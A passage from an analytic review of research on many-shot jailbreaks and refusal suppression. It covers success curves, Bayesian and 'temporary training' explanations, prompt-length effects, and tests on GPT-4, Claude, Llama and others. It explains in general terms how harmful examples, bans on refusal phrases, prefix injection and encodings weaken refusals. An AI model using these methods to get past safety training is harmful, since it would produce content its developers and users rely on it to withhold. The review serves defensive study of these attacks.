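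However, the shape of a curve is weak evidence about what produces it. In the researchers' own simplified mathematical model of in-context learning, two separate features each yield a power law. Similar power laws also appear when a model makes repeated attempts, with no examples to learn from. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) fitted them to success against the number of attempts, both for small models solving maths problems and for a jailbreak that keeps resubmitting variations of a request. The power laws fit most of the models in the jailbreak data, with the exception of Llama 3 8B.

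A power law may not be the best description. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) gave seven Llama and Gemma models (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) as many examples as their context windows would hold. The tasks included reasoning questions, personality questions and a set of harmful requests based on HarmBench. They fitted four formulas to the resulting probabilities: the power law, a bounded version that levels off at low n as well as high n, a logistic curve, and a formula derived from Bayes' theorem. The average errors ranged from 0.160 for the logistic curve to 0.168 for the power law, and most differences were not statistically significant.

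The choice of formula matters more for prediction. In a separate experiment on small models trained on artificial data, Arora and colleagues fitted each formula to the first 5% of the curve and used it to predict the rest. The Bayesian formula had the lowest error (0.049), followed by the power law (0.062) and the bounded power law (0.114). An extrapolation from a few dozen examples to a few thousand is therefore likely to depend on the formula. Many of the seven real models also got worse near the end of their context windows, so a smooth curve measured in the middle of a window may not continue to its end. The researchers dropped the last 10% of each window from the analysis.

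### Number of examples or length of prompt

In the original experiments, prompts with more examples were always longer, so the results alone cannot show which of the two matters. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* and concluded that length is the main factor. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 on 50 clearly harmful requests, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and GPT-4o as judge. They varied the number of examples at a given length by using longer or shorter examples, so that filling the context window took 128, 512 or 2,048 of them.

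In the main experiments, success peaked at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, declined as the prompt grew, and climbed again close to the maximum length. The late rise came at about the same length whether the prompt held 128 examples or 2,048. The examples' topic made little consistent difference, and varied examples did no better than examples on a single topic, contrary to what Anil and colleagues had found. Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples may explain the disagreement. They took theirs from public datasets, which may have been in the models' training data, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new ones.

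In the Llama models, harmless questions and answers, or even one example repeated hundreds of times, worked at least as well as harmful examples. In the Llama 3.1 models, meaningless filler text was also at least as effective. If these results held in general, they would undermine the idea that the model imitates a pattern of compliance.

In the main experiments by Kim and colleagues, each prompt opened with a malicious instruction, which is itself a jailbreak. When a harmless instruction replaced it, the models resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. The experiments therefore mostly measured how a prompt's length and content affect an attack that the instruction has already begun. A very long prompt might weaken the effect of safety training without teaching the model anything, and the instruction's effect could easily mask that of the examples. When Kim and colleagues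 tested Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning, harmful examples raised the success rate and harmless ones did not, as expected if the model learns from the examples.

Dai and Patel's result with harmless examples also suggests that length isn't the whole explanation, since adding them made the prompt longer but lowered compliance in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. Their prompts had at most 128 examples, and were probably too short to reach the lengths at which Kim and colleagues saw the late rise. Compliance could therefore rise because models imitate the examples over most of the range, and because of a more general failure near the limit of the context window.

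Dai and Patel also fitted a kind of power law, in which the odds of complying, rather than the negative log-probability of one response, are proportional to a power of one plus the number of harmful examples. Their results thus extend the basic finding to newer open models, using a measure closer to a success rate. The exception is GPT-OSS-20B, which behaved roughly as if its exponent were near zero.

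## Why examples can outweigh safety training

Success curves measure how quickly a few-shot attack gets easier, but they don't explain what the examples do to the model. Researchers have proposed three explanations. One is that the model uses the examples to infer what kind of speaker is answering. Another is that processing the examples has much the same effect as briefly training the model on them. The third is that a long prompt weakens refusal whatever it contains. More than one could be true, and much of the evidence fits all three.

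### Inferring the speaker

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writers, and a model predicts it better if it can tell from the context which kind wrote it. Xie and colleagues used a similar idea to explain in-context learning, and others have applied it to attacks, arguing that safety training makes a speaker who complies with harmful requests improbable but doesn't remove that speaker from the model. A compliant speaker is more likely than a refusing one to produce an example of compliance, so each example raises the probability of the compliant speaker. With enough examples, compliance becomes the likely continuation. "Speaker" here means a pattern in text, so the argument doesn't require the model to hold beliefs about anyone.

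Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect. If the examples count as independent pieces of evidence, then

odds after n examples = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)ⁿ

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the compliant speaker is to produce an example than the refusing speaker is. Suppose a model has been trained never to reveal how a novel ends. It starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the speaker gives endings away, and each example doubles those odds.

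| Examples | Odds of a compliant speaker | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1,000 | 50.6% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 1,000 | 97.0% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 1,000 | 99.9% |

The first five examples multiply the odds by as much as the next five, but a test that counted revealed endings would barely detect the effect of the first five. Lowering the prior odds to 1 in a million only raises the number of examples needed to reach even odds from 10 to 20. Making each example weaker evidence helps the developer much more. If each example multiplied the odds by 1.1, it would take 73 examples to get from 1 in 1,000 to even odds.

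Theorists had already split a language model's behaviour into hidden components of this kind, for instance in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023). Wei, Wang and colleagues used the same approach to explain their In-Context Attack. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful distribution, with weight λ, and a safe one, with weight 1 − λ. They then prove that an attacker needs no more than about

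k = (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

examples to bring the expected harmfulness of the answer to within ε of what the harmful distribution alone would produce. Δ measures how strongly each example points to the harmful distribution. With λ = 0.001, ε = 0.1 and examples that double the odds (Δ = ln 2), 15 examples are enough. For examples of refusing, 1 − λ replaces λ in the formula, and the number drops to 5. Wei, Wang and colleagues connect this asymmetry to their finding that one or two refusals could protect a model.

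The proof assumes that earlier conversation changes only the weights of the two distributions, not what either produces. If that were true, examples of discrimination should have made models more willing to help with deception, but in the many-shot experiments they did not. One could add more distributions to the theory, including one that produces discriminatory text but not deceptive text, but a theory with enough distributions could fit almost any result.

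The refusal experiments also fit imperfectly. When Wei, Wang and colleagues put refusals in front of ten harmful examples, the first refusal cut Vicuna's odds of complying by a factor of about 4.6, and the second by only 1.1. Equal and independent pieces of evidence would cut the odds by the same factor each time. (A success rate averages over many requests, so it isn't quite the odds for any one of them.)

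### Testing the inference account

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, turned this account into predictions and tested them on seven models that accept both images and text. They write the evidence as a sum:

log-odds of the harmful mode = log(λ / (1 − λ)) + k × (rα − (1 − r)β)

Here k is the number of examples, r is the share that are harmful, α is the average evidence from a harmful example, and β is the average counter-evidence from a benign one. The attack's success rate should therefore rise with the number of harmful examples and, when the total is fixed, with their share. Both predictions held in all seven models. The table gives the text-only results for three of them, as the percentage of prohibited requests that GPT-5, the judge, marked as answered.

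| Examples in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 19.3 | 21.5 |
| 4, all harmful | 29.2 | 37.6 | 43.5 |
| 8, a quarter harmful | 12.2 | 16.5 | 25.8 |
| 8, half harmful | 28.6 | 30.1 | 38.5 |
| 8, three quarters harmful | 34.8 | 36.1 | 50.3 |
| 8, all harmful | 35.7 | 40.1 | 53.1 |
| 12, all harmful | 46.9 | 50.5 | 61.7 |

With two harmful examples and six benign ones, the attack succeeded about as often as with no examples. In the formula, the two sets cancel out if each harmful example has about three times the weight of a benign one.

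Besides using examples, Zhang and colleagues applied small computed distortions to the text, including the final request, so even the row with no examples shows the effect of an attack. The distortions may be why they succeeded against GPT-5.4 when Polyakov and Kuznetsov, who used harmful examples in plain question-and-answer form, did not.

Later examples also help less than the first few, which the simple formula doesn't predict. On GPT-5.4, the first four harmful examples multiplied the odds of success by 3.4, the next four by 1.3 and the last four by 1.6. This may be partly because the harmful mode doesn't always produce a harmful answer, which would cap the success rate. Repetition may matter too. Zhang and colleagues add a term for redundant examples, and found that eight examples from a single harmful category worked less well than eight from several. On GPT-5.4, success rose from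 26.2% with one category to 41.9% with eight.

They offer two further pieces of evidence. They fitted an S-shaped curve to some of their measurements and predicted the others with an average error of about 3 percentage points. The curve is useful for forecasting, but we would expect an S-shape under any theory in which more harmful examples help the attack, up to a limit. They also sorted Qwen3-VL-8B's internal states into clusters and found that two clusters described them better than one, three or four. We would expect two clusters if the model switches between a safe and a harmful mode, but a model that sometimes refuses and sometimes complies might well have two clusters whatever the cause.

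### Does the evidence add up too quickly?

Independent evidence should change a model's behaviour much faster than the power law that Anil and colleagues measured. In the case where each example doubles the odds, the negative log-probability of a compliant speaker is 0.68 after 10 examples, 0.00095 after 20 and about a billionth after 40. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor, going from 10 examples to 40 would only halve the initial value, to 0.34. An attack that followed the simple Bayesian formula would do very little at first, then succeed within a few more examples, after which further examples would add almost nothing.

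Arora and colleagues offer a partial reply. Their Bayesian formula includes an efficiency coefficient K, which replaces n examples with K × n updates:

P(next example | n examples) = (p₊^(Kn+1) ρ₊ + p₋^(Kn+1) ρ₋) / (p₊^(Kn) ρ₊ + p₋^(Kn) ρ₋)

ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior weights of the behaviour that the examples show and of the alternative, and p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that each gives to an example. If K is 0.1, ten examples count as one. This is the Bayesian formula that fitted the seven Llama and Gemma models about as well as the power law.

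The coefficient slows the change but does not alter its shape. With K = 0.1, the invented model reaches even odds at 100 examples and 99.9% at 200, which is still a sharp transition. The comparison is also lenient, because Arora and colleagues measured errors in the probabilities, while the original power law described the logarithms of those probabilities. If a curve predicts 0.1% when the true probability is 1%, the error in probability is tiny, but the logarithms differ by 2.3. Their result shows that a Bayesian curve can fit the data about as well as a power law over the range they measured, but it does not explain why the logarithms follow a power law.

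Averaging might explain some of the gradual change. If each example doubles the odds of compliance for some requests and raises them by a tenth for others, some requests will tip after 10 examples and others after 73. The average will change gradually even though each request tips quickly. This would reconcile the gradual average with the inference account, but testing it requires curves for individual requests.

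The Bayesian formula can also describe what safety training changes. Arora and colleagues trained small models equally on text from five artificial sources, fine-tuned them on one source, and then used examples to bring back the others. Light fine-tuning mostly lowered the prior weight of the unwanted sources, though bigger models needed more fine-tuning for the same effect. Further fine-tuning also made the models less able to reproduce text from those sources. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning lowered the prior weight of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought that behaviour back.

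On this reading, safety training makes the compliant speaker unlikely without weakening the evidence from each example. That would explain the earlier finding that ordinary safety training raises the intercept and leaves the exponent roughly unchanged. But priors estimated from a Bayesian formula can't show that the model is doing Bayesian inference. Arora and colleagues report that formulas with no Bayesian basis fit equally well, and they claim only that their results are compatible with Bayesian inference.

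### Examples as temporary training

Developers fine-tune a model by gradient descent. For each training example, they compute how to adjust the weights so that the example's answer becomes more probable, and then take a small step in that direction. Someone with access to the weights Θ₀ could do this with N harmful examples:

Θ_harmful = Θ₀ − α × (∇L₁ + ∇L₂ + … + ∇L_N)

L is the loss, which falls as the harmful answer becomes more probable, ∇L is its gradient, and α sets the step size. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, argue that harmful examples in a prompt make the model process the request as if it had just been through harmful fine-tuning, although its stored weights stay the same.

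The evidence comes from the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers first recorded the activations for harmful and benign prompts with no examples, and reduced them to the two dimensions along which they varied most. Harmful and benign prompts fell into different regions. The researchers then placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activation at the final token. With one example, the activation stayed in the harmful region. It moved steadily towards the benign region as they added more, and with 16 it lay entirely on the benign side.

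By the end of a 16-example prompt, the model's internal state resembled its state for a harmless request, although the request had not changed. This finding is more specific than a higher success rate, but it doesn't establish the cause. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with harmless examples, so some of the shift could come from having any questions and answers in the prompt. The inference account also predicts a shift, because the model's state should change as a compliant answer becomes more likely.

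Chen and colleagues begin their mathematical argument with a layer of the model, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. If earlier text changes the input, one can get exactly the same output by keeping the original input and changing the weights instead. Suppose a layer has a single weight of 2, and the examples raise its input from 3 to 4. The output is 8, and a weight of 8/3 would give the same output with the original input of 3. Chen and colleagues apply this token by token and describe the result as a series of small, temporary weight updates.

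The rewriting works for any text, including soup recipes and nonsense, so it can't show that the updates resemble training on the harmful examples. To make that connection, Chen and colleagues write the request's internal representation Z(x) as though the model had taken one gradient step on the examples. They then keep only the first-order term, which is a good approximation when the step is small:

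change in Z(x) ≈ −(η / N) × (∇Z(x)∇L₁ + ∇Z(x)∇L₂ + … + ∇Z(x)∇L_N)

η is the size of the step. This shows how a small training step would move the representation. That the examples in a prompt cause such a step is an assumption, although Chen and colleagues present the formula as proof. In their limitations section they describe it as an approximation that leaves out some details of the architecture and of how each model was aligned.

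The formula also doesn't explain why more examples make the attack stronger, because it divides by N and so averages the examples' contributions instead of adding them. If every example pushes the representation by 0.2 in the same direction, the average push is 0.2 whether there is one example or 16, while the sum for 16 would be 3.2. Chen and colleagues use a sum in their equation for ordinary fine-tuning, but not in the one for the prompt. For the push to grow with more examples, η would have to increase with N, and the derivation gives no reason why it should. More examples could make the average push more consistent, since their differences would partly cancel, but that is a weaker effect than the steady accumulation Chen and colleagues describe.

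Their attack results are mixed on this point. The success rate on Qwen, as judged by Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, rose from 22.0% to 39.5% as the number of harmful examples increased from 32 to 256. On Llama it peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples. Their main table gives the same 39.5% and 63.5% for prompts with 32 examples, so at least some of these figures are mislabelled.

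### Induction heads

Both accounts need a mechanism in the model that can carry information from the examples to the answer. One candidate is the induction head. An attention head is a component that draws information from earlier tokens, and an induction head uses it to continue a repeated sequence. If "Oslo" followed "Norway" earlier in the text, the head makes "Oslo" more likely when "Norway" appears again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022) reports that these heads can also complete looser, more abstract patterns.

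Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short phase of training in which models also acquire most of their in-context learning ability. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the ability shifted too. They argue that induction heads may be the main source of in-context learning.

Induction heads could plausibly explain few-shot attacks too, since the repeated pattern there is a request followed by a compliant answer. But literal copying can't be the full explanation, because in Dai and Patel's experiments Llama 3.1 often copied the agreeable opening phrase from the examples and then refused anyway. If induction heads are responsible, they must carry something more abstract than the words, and Olsson and colleagues' evidence concerns in-context learning in general, not refusal. Induction heads also don't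 show whether the model is doing inference or temporary training, because it could use them for either.

### A long prompt without harmful examples

The third explanation is that harmful examples work mainly because they make the prompt longer. Safety training covers a limited range of prompts, and if most of them are short, the model may refuse less reliably when a request comes with tens of thousands of other tokens. This would be a case of mismatched generalisation, in which the model can still read and answer a long prompt but its safety training doesn't carry over to prompts of that length.

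Kim and colleagues favour this view, but their main experiments never tested length by itself. They always put the harmless examples and filler after a malicious instruction, and when they tried a harmless instruction, they kept the harmful examples. With the harmless instruction, the rise in success near the maximum length could therefore come from the length or the large number of harmful examples.

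Length alone does not easily explain some of their other results. Most models were weakest against prompts filled with ordinary prose at roughly ten times the length at which they were weakest against questions and answers. If only length mattered, the type of material should have made no difference. The fall in success at intermediate lengths is hard for all three explanations to account for, since more harmful examples should mean more evidence, more temporary training and a longer prompt. Success may fall because the malicious instruction loses influence as the examples push it further from the request.

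Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, come closer to the missing test. They combined 80 harmful requests from HarmBench with long, harmless text on a related topic. The text contained no malicious instructions or examples of compliance. A trained classifier judged whether each response carried out the request. The table gives the success rates for the request alone, the request with long harmless text, and a many-shot attack.

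| Model | Request alone | Long harmless text | Many-shot attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |

Harmless text alone can weaken refusal, at least in Llama and Qwen. Mistral also refused less often as the text got longer, but the requests didn't succeed more often, apparently because the model became worse at carrying them out. The harmless text had only a small effect on Gemini, where the many-shot attack worked best, and on Qwen the many-shot attack did no better than the plain request. The two kinds of prompt may have differed in length, but length alone doesn't easily explain such different results.

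Shah and colleagues also found that irrelevant text had a much smaller effect on Llama 3.1 8B than text on the request's topic, which limits how much of the effect length can explain. Kim and colleagues had found meaningless filler highly effective on the same model, but with a malicious instruction in the prompt. The two studies suggest that filler helps a jailbreak already in the prompt more than it weakens refusal directly. Relevant text is also evidence in the Bayesian sense, because several thousand words of factual prose on a subject make more of the same a likely continuation. The text's content may therefore explain part of the effect even on Llama.

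The position of the request also matters. In prompts of about 20,000 tokens, the success rate was markedly lower when the request came at the end. Few-shot attacks put the request there, so the effect that Shah and colleagues measured is probably weaker in these attacks than their main results suggest. Shah and colleagues think position matters because, in safety training, a refusal usually comes directly after a harmful request, as it would in a prompt that ends with the request.

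### Findings that separate the explanations

The best-known result, that success rises with the number of harmful examples, fits all three explanations. Experiments that keep the total number of examples fixed are more informative. In these, Zhang and colleagues, like Dai and Patel before them, found that success generally rose with the share of examples that were harmful. Prompt length alone doesn't explain this, or why the topic of the examples affected Anil and colleagues' results. Length is still a plausible additional cause, because Shah and colleagues got more compliance without showing the models any examples of compliance.

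Inference and temporary training are much harder to tell apart. Both predict that the content of the examples matters and that including refusals will make the attack less effective. The order of the examples could help to distinguish the two explanations. Independent evidence adds up to the same result in any order, whereas the most recent steps in training often have the most influence. Dai and Patel found that examples near the request tend to have more influence, which looks more like training, although a model that simply gives more weight to nearby text would show the same effect. Zhang and colleagues argue that placement doesn't matter, because success still rose with the number of harmful examples when they spread the examples over several turns of a conversation. But they changed only how the examples were divided between turns, not their order.

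Harmless examples are a problem for the simplest version of the inference account. A careful speaker and a compliant one would both answer a question about soup, so the answer should leave the odds of compliance unchanged. In Llama and Gemma, however, such examples lowered those odds. The account can still explain this if ordinary helpful exchanges are more typical of the careful speaker, as they might be after safety training. The OLMo results fit that idea, since harmless examples stopped strengthening the attack after preference training. The temporary-training account gives no definite prediction unless someone measures which way the harmless examples push the model.

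The two accounts may be compatible, since temporary training could be how the model computes the result that inference describes. An adjustment that makes the examples more probable will usually also favour the kind of speaker who would have written them. To test the claim about training directly, researchers could fine-tune a model on the 16 examples from Chen and colleagues' prompts, measure how far and in which direction the request's representation moves, and compare that with the drift the same examples cause when placed in the prompt. Harmless examples of the same length would serve as a control.

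## Refusal suppression rules out the usual forms of refusal

Unlike a few-shot attack, refusal suppression uses instructions, but it does not instruct the model to comply. The prompt combines the harmful request with rules that forbid apologies, disclaimers and words common in refusals. Any one of these could be a reasonable style rule, but a model that follows all of them has few of its usual ways to decline.

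Suppose someone asks a model to review a restaurant with good food and slow service. The model will probably praise the food, write "however", and criticise the service. If the prompt forbids "however", the model can still write "but" or start a new sentence about the wait. If the prompt also forbids "but", "unfortunately" and any negative sentence about the restaurant, the review will probably contain only praise, even though the user never asked for a favourable one.

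Prefix injection, by contrast, tells the model which words to begin with. Ordinary style limits also differ from refusal suppression, since a limit of 100 words, for example, allows "I can't help with that" as well as an answer. But the distinction isn't sharp, because a ban on long words excludes "unfortunately" and "apologise" whatever the user's reason for it. Wei and colleagues use the term style injection for attacks that impose a style in which the model's usual refusals are unlikely.

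### How a ban leads to an answer

Wei and colleagues attribute the success of refusal suppression to competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and in most conversations these aims don't conflict. An attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict, so the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing something very improbable.

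"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" describes two steps. First, the prompt forbids phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a model trained to follow instructions becomes less likely to open with them and more likely to start answering. Second, the model was pretrained on ordinary text, which rarely starts to answer a question and then abruptly refuses, so once an answer has begun, the most probable continuation is the rest of that answer.

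An invented case shows how much the first step can achieve. Suppose refusals hold 97% of the probability at the start of a reply and all other openings hold 3%. A ban that removes 95% of the refusals' share leaves them with 4.85 points, and the total is now 7.85 points. Dividing by that total, so that the probabilities add up to 100% again, gives the other openings 38%. In general, if refusals start with probability r and the ban removes a fraction b of it,

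new probability of other openings = (1 − r) / (1 − r + r × (1 − b))

| Share of refusal probability removed | Probability of other openings |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 95% | 38% |
| 99% | 76% |

Removing half of the refusals' probability hardly helps the attacker. The effect also depends on how likely the model was to refuse in the first place. If refusals had started at 99.9%, the ban that removes 95% of their probability would have raised the other openings only to about 2%.

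The calculation is a simplification because it treats the ban as if a program deleted the forbidden tokens and rescaled the rest. A model given the ban in its prompt recomputes every probability and may follow the ban only partly. The other openings also include refusals in unusual words. In one exchange that Wei and colleagues published, the rules excluded the stock opening "As an AI language model". GPT-4 began with "Being an AI language model" and declined without using any of the forbidden words.

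How much a ban on certain wording lowers the chance of refusal therefore depends on how a model words its refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found few apologies or hedges in the refusals it examined, and most of the models mainly gave ethical reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 92% of the time. The oldest models, GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, mostly refused without giving a reason, often in stock phrases. A ban on apologies and stock phrases would probably lower the chance of refusal less in the newer models, though a rule against negative remarks about the subject might still block some of the ethical reasons.

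### Tests on GPT-4 and Claude

Wei and colleagues tried 30 kinds of prompt, including controls, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used the 32 red-team requests and labelled the responses by hand. They counted an attack as successful if the response did not refuse and was harmful and on topic. They marked a response as unclear if it neither refused nor gave harmful, on-topic content, for instance because the model had misunderstood the prompt. The table gives the share of requests for which each attack succeeded.

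| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| The same rules inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Prefix injection with "Hello!" | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Style rules (short words, no punctuation) | 22% | 25% | 69% |
| Few-shot prompt | 53% | 0% | 6% |
| First combination | 56% | 66% | 0% |
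| Second combination | 69% | 84% | 3% |
| Third combination | 94% | 81% | 3% |

Refusal suppression succeeded on eight of 32 requests with GPT-4 and five of 32 with Claude. With so few requests, each one changes the success rate by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 13% to 42% for GPT-4 and 7% to 32% for Claude, so the results don't establish which model resisted better. Even an attack that failed on all 32 requests could have a true success rate of up to about 11%.

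The inverted rules invited the model to consider apologising, adding a disclaimer and so on. They kept the layout of the attack, so the layout alone can't explain why the original rules worked. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for GPT-4's results. If inverting the rules made no difference, the probability that all eight successes would come from the same version of the rules is 1 in 128. For Claude's five successes, it is 1 in 16.

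Inverting the rules doesn't isolate the effect of the ban, however, because the inverted version encourages refusal. Rules on an unrelated matter would be a more neutral control. The study's style rules are close to this, since they had the same layout but restricted punctuation and word length. They worked about as well as refusal suppression on GPT-4 and much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wei and colleagues attribute this to competing objectives too, because a professionally worded refusal doesn't fit the required style. But any demanding list of writing rules might make a model more likely to carry out the task, whichever words the list forbids. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because a limit on word length also excludes many of the words used in refusals.

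The prefix injection results provide evidence about the second step, in which the model continues an answer once it has begun. On GPT-4, an agreeable opening worked on seven requests and "Hello!" on only two, as expected if the opening affects what follows. Neither opening worked on Claude. Newer models can also change course after an agreeable opening, as Llama 3.1 often did in Dai and Patel's experiments.

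#### The few-shot prompt

The 53% for the few-shot prompt on GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of the examples, because the prompt's pretext and format may have contributed as much. According to the study's appendix, the prompt asked the model to continue a dataset of inappropriate requests and responses, supposedly to help classify such content. It gave the examples in a data format and put the real request last, without a response. Wei and colleagues describe the prompt as a combination of style injection and prefix injection.

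They also tried each kind of prompt with a harmless question whose answer was "unicorn". Neither GPT-4 nor Claude answered it correctly in the few-shot format. Claude refused all 32 harmful requests in this format, but its failure on the harmless question suggests that it may have been rejecting any request written that way.

#### Combinations

All three combinations used refusal suppression, prefix injection and an encoding that disguised the request. The second and third added further constraints. All three did far better on GPT-4 and Claude than refusal suppression or prefix injection alone. They almost always failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because it couldn't read the encoded requests.

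Whether the techniques strengthened one another is less clear. The encoding alone succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude. If the three techniques had worked independently, at least one would have succeeded on about 62% of requests with GPT-4 and 47% with Claude. The first combination succeeded on 56% and 66%, so on GPT-4 it did no better than three separate attempts might have. The techniques may have reinforced each other on Claude, but 32 requests are too few to be sure. Wei and colleagues didn't test the combinations without refusal suppression, so how much it contributed to their success is unknown.

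The combinations also worked on a larger set of 317 requests written by GPT-4, none of which GPT-4 or Claude would answer when asked plainly. The second and third combinations succeeded on 86% and 93% of these requests with GPT-4, and on 89% and 87% with Claude. The researchers did not test refusal suppression alone on this set. When they repeated the original test on GPT-4 at temperature 1, the same two combinations still succeeded in 74% and 84% of attempts.

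### Later tests

Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, applied refusal suppression to 667 requests and three models. An attack counted as successful if a trained classifier labeled the response as following the instruction. On all three models, attacks succeeded most often with requests for private or safety-critical information. Without an attack, the five models in the wider study had mostly responded to such requests by claiming not to know the answer, but had firmly refused requests for hateful content or help with malicious acts.

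The difference might mean that safety training treats private information as less serious. Harandizadeh and colleagues read it this way, but they acknowledge that filters outside the models could also explain it. Results for personal details are also harder to interpret because a model that hasn't learned someone's address can follow the instruction by inventing one, and the test measured whether the models tried to answer, not whether they revealed anything true.

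In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested attacks from the 2023 study alongside others. In preliminary trials, few of their 17 attacks worked on a June 2023 version of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 2. They then scored 37 attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 by how useful the answers were, and most scored well below the rates reported in the papers that introduced them. Stricter scoring explains some of the drop, and developers may also have trained their models against published attacks. The 25% measured on GPT-4 in spring 2023 is therefore a poor guide to how well refusal suppression would work today.

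### Does the training objective make the conflict unavoidable?

Wei and colleagues argue that bigger models and more data won't remove competing objectives, because the conflict comes from what training rewards. They argue that the InstructGPT objective makes a model trade safety against the drift penalty and the pretraining term even during safety training, and that an attacker can exploit this tradeoff.

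Developers usually train a separate reward model to score answers in place of people, and its scores contain errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the drift penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow range of answers that exploit those errors. For example, if the reward model overrated one polite paragraph, the language model might learn to give that paragraph in reply to everything.

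Leaving aside the pretraining term, training tries to maximise the following quantity for each prompt x:

average reward r(x, y) − β × KL divergence of π from π₀

Here y is an answer, π gives the trained model's probabilities, and π₀ gives those of the starting model, often called the base or reference model. A larger β means a heavier penalty for moving away from π₀. *EXACT* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible π. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so every answer must satisfy

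r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) = the same constant

Solving for π gives

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call this form a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered results that control theorists already had.

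The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward. The factor can be tiny, but it is never zero if the reward is finite. So any answer the starting model could give remains possible after training, even if its reward is very low.

#### Unlikely is not the same as likely enough

How unlikely a bad answer becomes depends on the gap between rewards, divided by β. For any two answers, the formula gives

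odds after training = starting odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to reveal how a novel ends by giving refusals the higher reward. Before training, the model reveals the ending 60% of the time and refuses 40% of the time. A user then adds a ban on refusal words that multiplies the starting model's odds of revealing the ending by 20. If the rewards stay the same, the formula implies that the ban also multiplies the trained model's odds by 20.

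| Reward gap divided by β | Reveals the ending, no ban | Reveals the ending, with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.14% |
| 20 | 3 in a billion | 6 in 100 million |

The forbidden answer is unlikely but possible in all three rows, but the ban would be of much use to an attacker only in the first. The formula supports the claim that training leaves harmful answers possible, but it doesn't show that they must remain likely enough to matter. They would also be possible without the penalty, because a language model gives some probability to every token however its developers trained it.

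The calculation also assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the reward for refusing is as large with the ban as without it, but neither is guaranteed. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical training methods only approximate this objective. Safety training may also never have included requests with such a ban, in which case the model's failure to refuse would partly be due to mismatched generalisation.

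#### Changing the penalty

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) blame the penalty more directly. They prove that an attacker who can shift a model's answers by a limited amount will probably find a jailbreak, unless the model's probability is already concentrated on very safe answers. The proof assumes that training has not eliminated harmful answers, and they justify this by noting that the penalty preserves whatever the starting model could say. They concede in a footnote that training can push the probability of such answers close to zero. Jailbreaks are therefore "unavoidable" only under conditions that stronger training might change.

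Their own remedy keeps the penalty but, for harmful requests, compares the trained model with the starting model's response to a safer version of the request, such as one that begins with a reminder about ethical standards. In the formula, this replaces π₀ with a distribution that already favours safe answers. A harmful answer then starts from a lower probability, and the same reward lowers it further.

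Su and colleagues tested the change on an openly available model, using a training method that learns directly from preferred and rejected answers. Compared with standard training, the new target lowered the attack success rate, averaged over ten attacks and a plain request, from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 AdvBench requests. The model scored 6.6 on MT-Bench, the test of general helpfulness, compared with 6.8 after standard training.

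The training target evidently matters, but harmful answers were still far from negligible after this change. The model was also poorly protected to begin with. After standard training, it answered 27.5% of HarmBench requests without any attack, and the new target reduced that only to 23.5%. This result is weak evidence of what a developer could achieve with a much larger safety effort.

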